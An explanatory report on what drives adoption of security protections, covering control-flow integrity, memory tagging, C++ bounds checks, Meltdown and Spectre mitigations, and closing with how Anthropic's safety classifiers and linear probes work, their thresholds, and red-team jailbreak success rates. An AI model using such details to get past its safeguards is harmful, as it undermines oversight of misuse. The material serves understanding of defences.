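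Having one owner is not enough, though. Google had left most of Android's ordinary programs unprotected, and Samsung adds about a third more files to Google's system, most of them without CFI. Xiaomi also builds on Android, and Becker and colleagues found call checks in 48 percent of programs and 65 percent of libraries on the Xiaomi 13. A technical limit is therefore unlikely to explain Google's much lower figures.

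### The work of applying it

After recommending CFI on its blog, the security firm Trail of Bits decided to apply it to osquery, a monitoring tool from Facebook that its engineers knew well. The firm planned to compare Clang's version with Control Flow Guard but never did. Trail of Bits' *The Challenges of Deploying Security Mitigations* (2017) instead describes the difficulty of getting the protections to work, and calls development cost an underappreciated part of any mitigation.

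Control-flow integrity failures often come from code that breaks the formal rules of C but has always worked. A programmer may declare that a function takes one kind of pointer and call it as if it took another. The processor treats both the same way, so nobody notices the mismatch until Clang's check compares the types and stops the program. Hand-written assembly causes similar errors because it has no types to compare. Developers can fix the code or put the function on a list of exemptions, which someone then has to maintain.

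Eight years after the osquery attempt, developers still had little guidance on using CFI, so Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM’s Control Flow Integrity*. LLVM offers seven variants of CFI, four that check function calls and three that check conversions between types. The researchers used earlier studies to rate each variant against four common classes of memory-safety bug. They suggest that developers switch on the most useful variant first, test the program, fix what breaks, and then try another.

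They also tried the variants on four programs with known bugs and publicly available attacks, including sudo, which lets Linux users run commands as an administrator. None of the four used CFI by default. The variant for calls through function pointers stopped two of the four attacks, and no variant stopped the other two. The only false positive was in the video tool Bento4, where a check on type conversions flagged old-fashioned but harmless code. Houy and colleagues report that reproducing the attacks and working out whether CFI had blocked them took considerable manual effort. They did not measure speed or count the hours, so their study shows the kind of work involved but not how much of it a typical project would need.

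A distribution might hesitate to adopt CFI because of the work of repairing the programs it breaks. As a rough calculation, suppose the distribution has 10,000 C and C++ programs, one in ten breaks under CFI, and each repair takes a day. The repairs would take 1,000 days, or between four and five years of full-time work, spread over many maintainers who may have to repeat some of it when the code changes. In the private adoption condition, this labour counts against adoption just as slower running does, and a faster processor does not reduce it.

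CFI is therefore good evidence that low overhead is not enough to make a protection universal. The average slowdowns of Control Flow Guard and LLVM 3.9 differed by only about two percentage points in 2016, but coverage ranges from nearly all files in Windows to almost none in Ubuntu. Compatibility and labour fit that pattern much better than speed does. There may be other reasons too. Houy and Bartel mention the known ways around CFI, and Google now writes some new Android code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory-safety bugs. Either could make fixing incompatible code seem less worthwhile.

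Control-flow integrity also protects a program less when the libraries it uses lack it. Clang's scheme has no list of permitted functions for an unprotected library, so it allows calls to any address inside one. Every protected Android program that Becker and colleagues examined relied on at least one such library, usually including the standard C library, which contains plenty of code useful to attackers. A maintainer who repairs a single program therefore gains little security until the maintainers of its libraries do the same.

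## Memory tagging and bounds checks

Control-flow integrity acts late in an attack, when a program is about to jump to an address that the attacker has overwritten. Memory tagging and bounds checks act earlier, when the program first reads or writes outside the memory it should use. Early versions, such as SoftBound, were too slow for wide use. By the end of 2025, Google was running a narrower set of bounds checks across its services with an average slowdown of 0.3 percent, and Apple was selling phones with memory tagging always on. Either the overhead fell and the companies then adopted the protections, or the companies decided to adopt them and paid to reduce the overhead. The two explanations lead to different predictions about protections that still have high overhead.

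### How memory tagging works

Arm, which designs the processors in most phones, introduced its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2018. MTE divides memory into blocks of 16 bytes and gives each block a 4-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. When a program asks for memory, the allocator (the software that hands memory out) tags the blocks it provides and stores the same tag in spare bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags at every read or write and raises an error if they differ.

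Suppose the 16-byte buffer for the user name has tag 4 and the next block has tag 1, as in a similar example in *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (Kaushik, Madhav and colleagues, 2025). If someone sends 40 bytes, the first 16 fit. The 17th falls in the block with tag 1 while the pointer still has tag 4, so the processor raises an error. The allocator can guarantee this result by never giving neighbouring buffers the same tag.

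Tagging catches some other bugs only with a certain probability. In a use-after-free bug, a program frees memory but keeps a pointer to it, then uses that pointer after the memory holds something else. If the allocator gives the reused memory a random new tag, there is a 1 in 16 chance that it matches the old one and the bug goes undetected. An attacker who can retry has about an even chance of getting through within 11 attempts. But nearly every failed attempt crashes the program, which can alert the victim and send the software's maker a report of the bug. In *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this could seriously damage the spyware business, because its most valuable exploits cost millions of dollars and sellers have to reuse them many times to recover that money.

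Kaushik and colleagues cite a Microsoft analysis of how many bugs tagging would catch. Overflows into a neighbouring buffer, which tagging can always detect, made up about 13 percent of the reported bugs. Use-after-free bugs and more distant out-of-bounds accesses made up another 53 percent. Tagging does not detect an overflow that stays inside a single allocation, such as one field of a record spilling into the next. An attacker who learns a tag can also forge a matching pointer.

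The processor can check tags immediately or with a delay. With immediate checking, it blocks a mismatched access before it completes. With delayed checking, the access goes ahead and the processor sets a flag, which the operating system usually reads at the program's next system call. An attacker can use the delay, and developers have more trouble finding the instruction that caused the error. Immediate checking is harder to make fast because each write has to wait for its tag.

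### The same feature on different chips

Noh and colleagues measured how much tagging slowed a set of test programs on Google's Pixel 8, the first phone to offer it. On the phone's fastest core, the average slowdown was 8 percent with delayed checking and 56 percent with immediate checking. One program, which searches protein sequences, took 6.64 times as long with immediate checking. Excluding that program reduces the average for immediate checking to about 36 percent. They traced the worst results to the fastest core's design, which makes it process writes one at a time when immediate checking is on. The phone's mid-sized core slowed by 18 percent even with delayed checking.

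Apple's M5, a laptop chip, slowed by only about 2 percent on average with immediate checking. The comparison somewhat favors the M5 because the researchers tested it with a newer set of programs. AmpereOne, a server chip, slowed by 10 percent on the older set and 3 percent on the newer one. Even AmpereOne's 10 percent slowdown is far below 56 percent. Some programs slowed much more than average on the M5, including one compiler test that ran 29 percent slower.

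The tags also take up memory. Four bits for every 16 bytes is about 3 percent, so a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory would set aside about 250 megabytes. Setting aside the same share is expensive for a cloud company with terabytes of memory in each server. Ampere avoided this by storing the tags in bits that server memory normally uses for error correction.

### Three choices of default

Apple introduced its version, Memory Integrity Enforcement, with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air in September 2025. It is always on and uses immediate checking for the kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 70 other system processes. According to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, the project took five years. Apple found weaknesses it considered unacceptable in Arm's original design, worked with Arm on a revised specification, and gave up chip area, processor speed and memory to support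 it. To reduce the number of checks, Apple uses tags only for smaller allocations that its allocators cannot protect by separating different types of data in memory.

Apple says the slowdown is minimal but gives no figure. Its own attack team tried to rebuild earlier spyware attacks against the new system and could not get any of them to work, even after swapping in new bugs. That is encouraging, though outside attackers may find methods that Apple's team missed.

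Google had worked with Arm on tagging since 2018 and included it in a phone, the Pixel 8, two years before Apple, but only as a setting for developers. Android Developers' *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)* still warns that on some devices turning it on may reduce speed or stability and is not recommended for normal use. Since Android 16, Google has also included tagging in Advanced Protection, a package of stricter settings for people who expect attacks. Users who choose the package cannot turn tagging off separately, but the tagging covers only a few system processes.

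GrapheneOS, an independent, privacy-focused version of Android, made a third choice on the same Pixel hardware. It began using tagging across its system in October 2023, the month the Pixel 8 came out.

| System | Default | Who chose it | Coverage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 17 and iPhone Air | Always on | Apple | Kernel and over 70 system processes; other companies' apps opt in |
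| Google's Android on Pixels | Off | Google | A few system processes, under Advanced Protection |
| GrapheneOS on Pixels | On | GrapheneOS | Kernel and nearly every system process; most other apps opt in |

GrapheneOS accepted the slowdown on Pixels, so it was evidently tolerable for some users. But those users chose the system for security, while Google has to satisfy people who bought a Pixel for the camera. All three systems leave most third-party apps unprotected unless someone opts in. Apple's attack team regards messaging and social media apps as likely entry points, so developers decide whether to protect some of the most exposed programs. GrapheneOS complains that neither Apple nor Google encourages them to use tagging.

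Most Pixel owners would not have noticed that the Pixel 11, which went on sale in August 2026, lacked memory tagging. GrapheneOS noticed because it could not finish adapting its system to the phone. It accused Google of cutting the feature to save money and told people not to buy the phone. GrapheneOS was wrong about the hardware. The chip supported tagging, but the firmware had switched it off, as Android Authority's *The Pixel 11 may not be a lost cause for GrapheneOS* (2026) reports. In November, GrapheneOS found that the overhead was similar to that of earlier Pixels (Simons, *GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 is almost here*, 2026). Google's December update enabled the hardware (Keverenge, *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support*, 2026). The anoni.net community's *Conditions for GrapheneOS support on the Pixel 11* (2026) found no explanation from Google as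 of mid-November, so cost-cutting, poor performance and unfinished firmware all remain possible reasons.

Tagging is slowly reaching other devices. Motorola's Signature 27 has it through a Qualcomm chip, and GrapheneOS plans to support that phone before the Pixel 11. In April 2026, Android Authority found text in a Samsung app for an optional tagging switch, including a warning that tagging could slow the phone. Makers of PC processors announced a similar feature, ChkTag, in late 2025.

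### Google's bounds checks

A bounds check compares a requested position with the length of the data. If a program tries to read the twelfth entry in a list of ten, the check stops it before it reads memory past the end of the list. Java, Python and Rust do this by default, but C++ traditionally does not. Most C++ programs get their lists and other common data structures from a standard library, so the library's maintainers can add the checks there, and developers get them by recompiling.

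The LLVM project did this for its library, libc++. LLVM's *[RFC] Hardening in libc++* proposed four modes, from "unchecked" to a thorough debugging mode, and kept "unchecked" as the default because it did not slow programs at all. Each company therefore had to decide whether to turn the checks on. Google did so in its Chrome browser in 2022 and later made them the default on its servers, including performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube.

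Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) puts the average slowdown at 0.30 percent. Several things kept it low. The compiler removes the check from any loop that it can prove never runs past the end of a list. In her 2025 talk *Safety at Scale*, Google's Kinuko Yasuda credited Apple's efficient work on the library, as well as other languages that check bounds, which drove improvements in LLVM that also benefited C++. Google recompiled its programs using records of how they normally ran, so that the compiler could prioritize the busiest parts. Its engineers then removed an unnecessary check, which lowered the slowdown from 0.35 to 0.30 percent.

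Even 0.3 percent is a lot for a company of Google's size. In a fleet of a million servers, it would use the capacity of 3,000. But besides protecting against attackers, the checks uncovered over 1,000 bugs, some more than a decade old, and fixing them reduced one common type of crash by 30 percent. Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 bugs a year. They also disrupted an exercise in which Google's own staff attacked its systems.

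Google rolled out the checks over about two years, first in tests, then in trial versions of its services, then on a few live services, and finally almost everywhere. Its engineers had to reassure the teams behind roughly 100,000 services, who worried about the slowdown and about new crashes, since a bug that had occasionally corrupted data unnoticed would now stop the program every time. Google left out a very small number of components and has been trying to reduce that number. In a handful of places where speed matters most, programmers may skip the check on a particular access, but they must mark it as unsafe, and someone reviews it. These narrow exceptions let Google keep the checks on by default everywhere else.

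The checks do not cover pointers that bypass the library's data structures, and Google's code declares about 10 million pointers. The checks also do not prevent use-after-free bugs. Yasuda said that checking for those at runtime still adds several times as much overhead as checking bounds. The C++ specialist Herb Sutter explains that other C++ developers can now adopt similar protection more easily because the C++26 standard includes a hardened library.

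### Which came first

Bounds checks were already fast enough for Google's live services, but Yasuda's team assumed they were too slow until it tried them. Most of the compiler improvements already existed, and Google's own later fix reduced the slowdown by only 0.05 percentage points. The computer scientist John Regehr had earlier suggested in *Memory Safe C/C++* that people might overrate slowdowns because they feel them immediately, whereas the damage from security bugs comes later. An outdated belief about the size of a slowdown can also lead people to overrate it, and measuring the slowdown is enough to correct that belief.

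Apple first decided that its memory tagging should check immediately and always be on, then spent five years on chips and software to make that fast enough. This is Apple's own account, written after the project succeeded, and it may make the plan look tidier than it was. But the chip design supports it, because a company does not give up chip area for a feature it may never switch on.

Investment in hardware does not guarantee adoption. Intel added a bounds-checking feature, MPX, to its processors, but compiler makers supported it for a while and then dropped it (Song, Ying and colleagues, 2021, *A Comprehensive and Cross-Platform Test Suite for Memory Safety*). Kaushik and colleagues blame slowdown, memory use and the need to rewrite code. Intel also depended on other companies to make MPX useful, whereas Apple controlled the processor, the allocators and the operating system. But such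 control was not enough, as with control-flow integrity, because Google has similar control over its Pixels and still left tagging off.

These cases complicate the 10 percent rule, because a slowdown depends partly on how much work has gone into reducing it. Many of the unused designs the rule is based on were research prototypes that no large company had tried to speed up. The rule therefore predicts best when the adopter has to take a protection as it is, like a Linux distributor choosing a compiler setting, and less well when the adopter is a phone maker that can redesign the system and spread the expense over every phone it sells.

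### Lockdown Mode

Apple made the opposite choice with Lockdown Mode, an optional setting it introduced in 2022 for people whom spyware makers might target, such as journalists and activists. It turns off the part of Safari that translates JavaScript into machine code, a complicated component that has had many exploitable bugs. Demanding websites become much slower and some stop working properly, though users can exempt sites they trust. The setting also blocks calls from strangers and most types of message attachment.

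Few people would accept Lockdown Mode on an ordinary phone. Suppose it is as annoying as the 30 percent slowdown that Hastings and colleagues priced at about $1,617 a year, and that it halves the risk of an attack that would do $100,000 of harm to the phone's owner. Lockdown Mode is then worth using if the yearly chance of such an attack without it is above about 3.2 percent. A journalist investigating a government might well face that risk. For someone whose yearly chance is one in a million, the protection is worth five cents a year.

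Memory Integrity Enforcement is aimed at the same spyware, and Apple says that the vast majority of its users will never be targets. Most of them would have little reason to turn it on if it were an optional mode that noticeably slowed their devices. Because Apple kept the slowdown small, it could protect everyone without asking, including people who do not know they are at risk. Lockdown Mode misses those people because users have to switch it on themselves. A journalist's sister may never think to do so, even though spyware on her phone could reveal where the journalist is staying.

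## Protections against Meltdown and Spectre

Memory tagging and control-flow integrity have spread slowly, but page-table isolation went from its first Linux patches to Linux, Windows and macOS computers around the world in under three months, even though it slowed some programs by more than 20 percent. The reason was Meltdown and Spectre, two kinds of processor flaw that became public in January 2018. After the alarm had passed, developers and computer owners reviewed the new protections and narrowed or removed several of those that slowed computers the most.

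### How a correct program leaks

A processor calculates much faster than it can fetch data from memory. To avoid waiting, it predicts what the program will do next and carries on, which engineers call speculative execution. As Behrens (2022) explains in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, the prediction is usually right and the processor keeps the results. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the data it fetched by mistake stay in the cache, a small store of recently used memory that it can read quickly.

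Suppose a program holds a list of ten entries and correctly checks that any requested position is within the list. An attacker first requests valid positions many times, until the processor predicts that the check will pass. The attacker then requests position 5,000 when the processor has to fetch the list's length from memory. While the processor waits for the length, it proceeds as if the check will pass and reads whatever is at position 5,000, such as a password byte with the value 83. The program then uses that value to choose one of 256 places in a second table, so the processor loads place 83 into the cache. When the check fails, the processor discards the result, but place 83 stays in the cache. The attacker can time a read of each of the 256 places and learn the byte's value from which read is fastest.

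This is the first variant of Spectre. The program has no memory-safety bug, and a bounds check like those Google added to its C++ code does not prevent the leak. In the second variant, the attacker trains the processor to guess the wrong destination for a call through a function pointer, so that it briefly runs code the attacker has chosen from what is already in the victim's memory. Meltdown works because most Intel processors of the time, and some from other makers, read a memory location before they finished checking whether the program had permission. A program could use this to directly read the kernel's memory, which can include other programs' data.

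Making the processor wait instead of guessing would stop these leaks, but speculation provides much of a modern processor's speed. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (2018) singles out this remedy for its huge loss of performance. Developers therefore mostly kept speculation and made the processor do extra work at the boundaries between programs that should not see each other's data, or between a program and the kernel. How much a program slows down depends largely on how often it crosses these boundaries.

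### Page-table isolation

Operating systems used to include the kernel's memory in every program's page table, the map from the program's addresses to physical memory. A permission flag was supposed to keep the program out. Page-table isolation replaces the single map with two. The map used while the program runs leaves out all kernel data except what is needed to enter and leave the kernel, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)*. Meltdown cannot read memory that is missing from the map. But the processor now has to switch maps whenever the program makes a system call (a request to the kernel, such as to read a file) and switch back afterwards. On older systems, each switch also erases the processor's store of recent address lookups, so the processor has to repeat them.

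Researchers designed an early version of kernel page-table isolation, called KAISER, in 2017 to protect the kernel's address randomisation. They estimated a slowdown below 5 percent (Gruss, Hansen and Gregg, 2018, *Kernel Isolation*). The first patches for Linux appeared at the end of October 2017. *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) reported that they were close to final by 20 December, and described their purpose as hiding the kernel's layout. Meltdown was still secret. After the flaw became public, *A page-table isolation update* (Corbet, 2018) reported that the Intel engineer Dave Hansen had done much of the work in response to it.

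Microsoft and Apple had to write their own versions. Apple released its version in December 2017, and Microsoft followed in January 2018. Some Windows drivers and antivirus programs stopped working because they relied on the old arrangement, and later updates fixed them. Similar problems had delayed non-executable memory on Windows for years.

In terms of the private adoption condition, the estimated harm had risen, while the protection's performance overhead had not fallen. Any program on an affected computer might now read the kernel's secrets. Adoption was also easier because operating system makers could add the protection without asking application developers to do anything. And because all three big systems adopted it at nearly the same time, none of them could gain much of a speed advantage by leaving it out. Linux does not use page-table isolation on AMD processors, because they were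 not vulnerable to Meltdown.

### What the protections cost

Gregg, who worked on performance at Netflix, called the slowdowns from the Meltdown protections the largest he had ever seen in the Linux kernel. In *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (2018), he measured how the slowdown grew with the number of system calls. Prout, Arcand and colleagues tested a supercomputer at MIT Lincoln Laboratory with the protections on and off in *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018). *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux's core operations* (2019) reports tests of individual kernel operations. Behrens compared eight processors released between 2014 and 2021.

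| Workload | Protections tested | Slowdown | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test program at the system-call rate of Netflix's databases | Page-table isolation | 2.6%, or 1.1% with newer processor support | Gruss and colleagues |
| MySQL database | Page-table isolation | 3 to 5% | Gregg |
| Individual kernel operations | Page-table isolation | 22% on average, 63% for receiving network data | *An analysis of performance evolution of Linux’s core operations* |
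| Opening network connections | Meltdown and Spectre | 15 to 21% | Prout and colleagues |
| Writing to a local disk one byte at a time | Meltdown and Spectre | 50% | Prout and colleagues |
| Training a small neural network | Meltdown and Spectre | 16% | Prout and colleagues |
| JavaScript in Firefox | All on by default | 15 to 25% | Behrens |
| Programs that mostly calculate | All on by default | About 0% | Behrens |

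The highest figures come from tests that do almost nothing except call the kernel. Gruss and colleagues slowed a program by more than 800 percent, but only with over 10 million system calls a second on each processor. Netflix's busiest services, its databases, made about 50,000 a second on each processor. Gregg expected Netflix's systems to slow down by between 0.1 and 6 percent, and by less than 2 percent after tuning. Datadog's *The Meltdown/Spectre Saga* reports that, across the customers' computers the company monitors, the average increase was less than 1 percent of total processor use and disappeared after nine days. The typical slowdown was therefore well within the rough 10 percent limit that Szekeres and colleagues proposed, so the case is weaker evidence against that limit than it appears from the early tests.

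But some users had slowdowns far above the average. The Lincoln Laboratory supercomputer runs a lot of experimental code that researchers use once and never optimise. Improving this code had not been worth the staff's time when system calls were fast.

For programs that mostly calculate, Prout and colleagues found a 16 percent slowdown and Behrens found almost none, but the two studies compared different things. Nearly all of the slowdown Prout and colleagues found came from an update to the processor's microcode, its built-in control software. A 15 percent slowdown remained when they switched off every protection in Linux. Behrens switched the protections on and off in Linux, which would miss a slowdown caused by microcode alone. The studies also used different programs and processors.

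Some of these slowdowns soon shrank. Operating systems began to use PCID, a feature many processors already had, which lets them keep recent address lookups when they change maps. In one of Gregg's tests, PCID cut a 2.1 percent slowdown to 0.5 percent, and storing memory in larger pages turned it into a 3 percent gain, although larger pages could also have sped up an unprotected system. For the second variant of Spectre, the cloud operator T-Systems described an early kernel fix's effect on performance as "dramatic". Developers then found a faster alternative, the retpoline, in which the compiler replaces vulnerable jumps with instructions that keep the processor from guessing the destination.

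New hardware removed most of the remaining slowdown for programs that call the kernel often. On a set of kernel tests, Behrens measured a slowdown of more than 30 percent on older Intel processors and less than 3 percent on the latest, which no longer need page-table isolation. JavaScript did not benefit, because its slowdown comes from protections against attacks that still work on new processors. For years, browser makers have kept the protections of this kind that are built into their browsers, probably because a browser runs code from every website its user visits.

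Developers do not always switch to a better protection when one exists. Randal (2023) observes in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* that newer protections tend to be faster and more thorough, yet the older ones remain the most popular despite their limited benefits and heavy slowdowns.

### Linux reverses a default

Page-table isolation stayed on by default, but STIBP, a protection against the second variant of Spectre, was on by default for every program for only a few weeks. Many processors use hyperthreading, which runs two streams of instructions, called threads, on each core at once. The two threads share the predictor that guesses where jumps will go, so a hostile program on one thread can influence the predictions for a program on the other. Linux could already clear the predictor when a core switched between programs, but this does not help when both programs are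 running at the same time. STIBP is a processor setting that stops one thread from controlling the other's predictions.

Jiri Kosina, a developer at the Linux company SUSE, wrote a patch that switched STIBP on for every program. Linux's maintainers accepted it at the start of version 4.20's development. In November 2018 they also copied it into four stable series, the released versions that receive fixes. Reports of slower computers soon followed.

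On 18 November, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, proposed undoing the change in *STIBP by default.. Revert?* (2018). He complained that nobody had mentioned how bad the slowdown was, and that it reached 50 percent on some workloads. He argued that people who were really worried had already turned hyperthreading off, which was apparently faster than using STIBP. He wanted everyone else to get a default that "doesn't kill performance", with a warning and a way to switch the protection on. He later called STIBP a "go really slow" mode and explained that on existing processors it in effect disabled this kind of prediction altogether.

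Kosina (2018), in *Re: STIBP by default.. Revert?*, answered that his own tests had been too noisy to be conclusive and that he had seen published figures of 3 to 20 percent. He considered the threat practical, because JavaScript in one browser tab might steal private data from another. He wrote that he had submitted his own patch because Intel had provided neither a patch nor guidance for this problem in almost a year. He could accept an opt-in setting, but he opposed simply removing the patch, because users would then have no protection except turning hyperthreading off.

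The maintainers removed STIBP from three of the four stable series within days. Corbet (2018), in *Taming STIBP*, reports that it stayed in the fourth, 4.18, only because that series no longer received updates. A set of 28 patches then replaced the blanket default. Gleixner (2018), in *x86/speculation*, let each program request the protection, and another patch switched it on automatically for programs that use seccomp, a Linux feature that restricts the requests a program can make to the kernel. Phoronix's *Benchmarking The Work-In-Progress Spectre/STIBP Code On The Way For Linux 4.20* lists Chrome, Firefox and Docker among the programs that use or can use seccomp. Torvalds merged the patches about two weeks after his complaint, and Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance* found that they restored the lost speed.

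This compromise protected many of the people Kosina was worried about without their having to do anything. A browser's developers could make the decision for all its users, unlike with Apple's Lockdown Mode. A video encoder that runs no untrusted code kept its full speed. Anthropic has also narrowed safety classifiers on its AI models after launch.

Ingo Molnar, one of the maintainers, promised to require performance measurements before accepting any future mitigation. Those measurements would have exposed the problem with STIBP before it reached stable kernels. But he made no similar promise to measure how much risk a mitigation removes, which is harder. Under such a rule, critics of a protection that slows the system can cite a measured slowdown, while its supporters still have to argue from demonstrations and plausible scenarios.

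The automatic protection for sandboxed programs also ended with Linux 5.16, released in January 2022. The kernel stopped applying both STIBP and a protection against a related attack, Speculative Store Bypass, to these programs by default. Behrens had found that the Speculative Store Bypass protection contributed to Firefox's slowdown. Programs can still enable both protections, but when Behrens wrote, Firefox did not enable the one against Speculative Store Bypass.

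### Who switches the protections off

Linux owners can also remove protections themselves. The Linux kernel documentation lists a startup option, "nopti", that disables page-table isolation. Since 2019, a single option, "mitigations=off", has disabled all the optional processor protections together. It is a blunt tool, because someone who wants to give up one protection may have no reason to give up the others. Linux 6.17, released in September 2025, added controls by type of attack. An owner can now decide separately about attacks by a program on the kernel, by one program on another, by a virtual machine on its host, by one virtual machine on another, and between threads on the same core. (A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and cloud companies run many of them on each physical server.)

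There seems to be no good count of how many people use these options. Kosina assumed that people who did not care about Spectre had already disabled the protection against its second variant. One reader of the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog keeps the protections on the laptop he uses for browsing but turns them off on several powerful computers that never go online, where he sees performance differences of up to 30 percent. This is only an anecdote, but the choice makes sense because an attacker normally has to run code on the victim's computer to use Meltdown or Spectre, and there are few ways to do that on an offline machine that runs only its owner's programs.

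Cloud companies are in the opposite position, because they rent virtual machines to strangers who may share a processor. Suppose a research group has 100 offline servers that cost $5,000 a year each, and the protections make its programs take 15 percent longer. It would need 15 more servers, or $75,000 a year, to do the same work. If a leak would do $1 million of damage, the protections are worth having only if they lower the yearly chance of one by at least 7.5 percentage points, which is implausible for computers that nobody else can reach. A cloud company with 100,000 servers at the same price and an overhead of 2 percent would pay $10 million a year. But if customers left after learning that strangers could read their data, it might lose $1 billion, so the protections would be worth having if they lowered the yearly chance of that by one percentage point.

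Even cloud companies do not use every available protection. *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, a 2022 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, warned that virtual machines faced significant risks from malicious neighbours. Complete protection would require clearing several of the processor's internal stores very often and pausing the other thread on a core. The speakers called the resulting slowdown unacceptable in realistic conditions and proposed a new way of isolating memory in the kernel instead. Linux makes a similar compromise on ordinary computers. Fully closing a related flaw in some processors would require turning off hyperthreading, but Linux leaves it on because its developers judged the risk acceptable given how much speed would be lost.

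The off switches also do not recover all of the lost speed, because they leave the microcode update in place. Prout and colleagues pointed out that the owner of a closed system might need that update to fix an unrelated problem, and would then have to accept the slowdown too.

### Ubuntu's graphics decision

In 2025, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, removed a Spectre protection from Ubuntu's package of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs run general calculations on Intel's graphics processors through the OpenCL and Level Zero interfaces. An Ubuntu bug report estimated that these calculations could run up to 20 percent faster without the protection. On 6 June, Ubuntu's developers accepted a new version of the package for Ubuntu 25.10, and McKee (2025), in *[ubuntu/questing-proposed] intel-compute-runtime 24.52.32224.13-0ubuntu4 (Accepted)*, summed up the change as "Disable GPU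 Spectre mitigations".

Canonical and Intel agreed that the Linux kernel already dealt with Spectre, so a second protection in the runtime no longer added enough security to justify the slowdown. People who run a modified kernel without those patches would get a warning. Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance* reports that Intel already left the protection out of the ready-made versions it publishes. Games are unlikely to run faster, because they do not use the two interfaces. PC Gamer's *Security mitigations in Intel's GPUs rob up to 20% of their compute* argues that workstations doing long calculations are less exposed to malware than an average gaming PC.

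Schneier (2025), in *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*, agreed with the decision. He wrote that these attacks are hard to get working, that extracting useful data with them is not easy, and that attackers have much easier methods. Several of his readers disagreed. One quoted an admission that the change might open an unknown avenue of attack. Another objected that Schneier's argument assumes all attacks of this kind have been found, although researchers have kept finding new ones since 2018. When a third reader said he had heard of no real attacks, the second replied that people who do not look for attacks will not find them.

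For the Compute Runtime, Canonical has the better argument. The kernel's protection remains, so users lose only a second layer, and that layer probably removed a small fraction of the risk in the private adoption condition. The critics' objection is stronger against "mitigations=off", which leaves no other layer of protection in place. A lack of known attacks since 2018 would also be a poor reason to remove the kernel's protections, because most of the computers attackers might have targeted during those years had them switched on.

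## Safety classifiers on Anthropic's models

A safety classifier is a smaller AI model that checks requests to a large model and the large model's answers, and blocks anything it scores as too dangerous. It works much like an exploit mitigation. The large model still contains information that could help someone make a chemical weapon, just as a protected program still has its bug, but an attacker has more trouble using either. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has long run classifiers on its products. They use computing power and block some harmless requests. Anthropic had cut the extra computing to about 1 percent by January 2026, but the blocking of harmless requests became a much bigger problem that June, when it released Claude Fable 5.

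### How a classifier works

Anthropic's researchers first write a list of permitted and forbidden content, which they call a constitution. For example, the list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, and the researchers train the classifiers on them.

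In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used two classifiers. One reads the user's request, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier updates its score with each token (a word or part of a word), so the system can cut off an answer that becomes dangerous partway through.

The researchers also have to choose a threshold, the score above which the system blocks a request. Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95 of those and blocks 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests, more than ten for every dangerous one it catches. A lower threshold might catch some of the five it missed, but it would block more harmless requests.

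An early prototype had a very low threshold for blocking. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. But it also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would have made it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues listed many more kinds of permitted content, reset the thresholds, and built the classifiers from a model smaller than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they were protecting. In automated tests, 86 percent of jailbreak attempts succeeded without the classifiers and under 5 percent with them. The improved system needed 23.7 percent more computation than unprotected Sonnet and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

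Those two figures come from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers extended the improved method to biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false-positive rate was about 1.74 percent. The 0.38-point increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that it was not statistically significant. People who asked about chemistry had more trouble than the average suggests.

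### How the computing cost fell

The overhead of 23.7 percent was well above the rough 10 percent limit for exploit mitigations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the older system's overhead and refusals had limited its practical use. They first replaced the classifier that read only requests with one that reads the answer alongside the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but took 50 percent more computation than the older system.

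They then saved most of that by examining only suspicious exchanges closely. A small classifier checked everything and passed about 10 percent of the traffic to a larger, more accurate one. The small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange. If the larger one uses 1 unit per exchange, the two-stage version uses an average of 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units, less than half as much. The small classifier can also raise many false alarms, because users notice nothing unless the larger classifier gives a high score too.

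In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which needs very little computation because it reuses work the large model has already done. As the model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally discards. The probe multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results to get a danger score. For an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimated about 377,000 calculations per token for a probe and 8 billion for a small separate classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier blog post by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, put a probe's overhead at 0.1 percent, compared with about 25 percent for a separate classifier. The 0.1 percent is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret.

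The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the larger classifier. The system therefore uses about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, an eighth of the previous version's 0.43.

| System | Computation, older system = 100 | Share of queries refused | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
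| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
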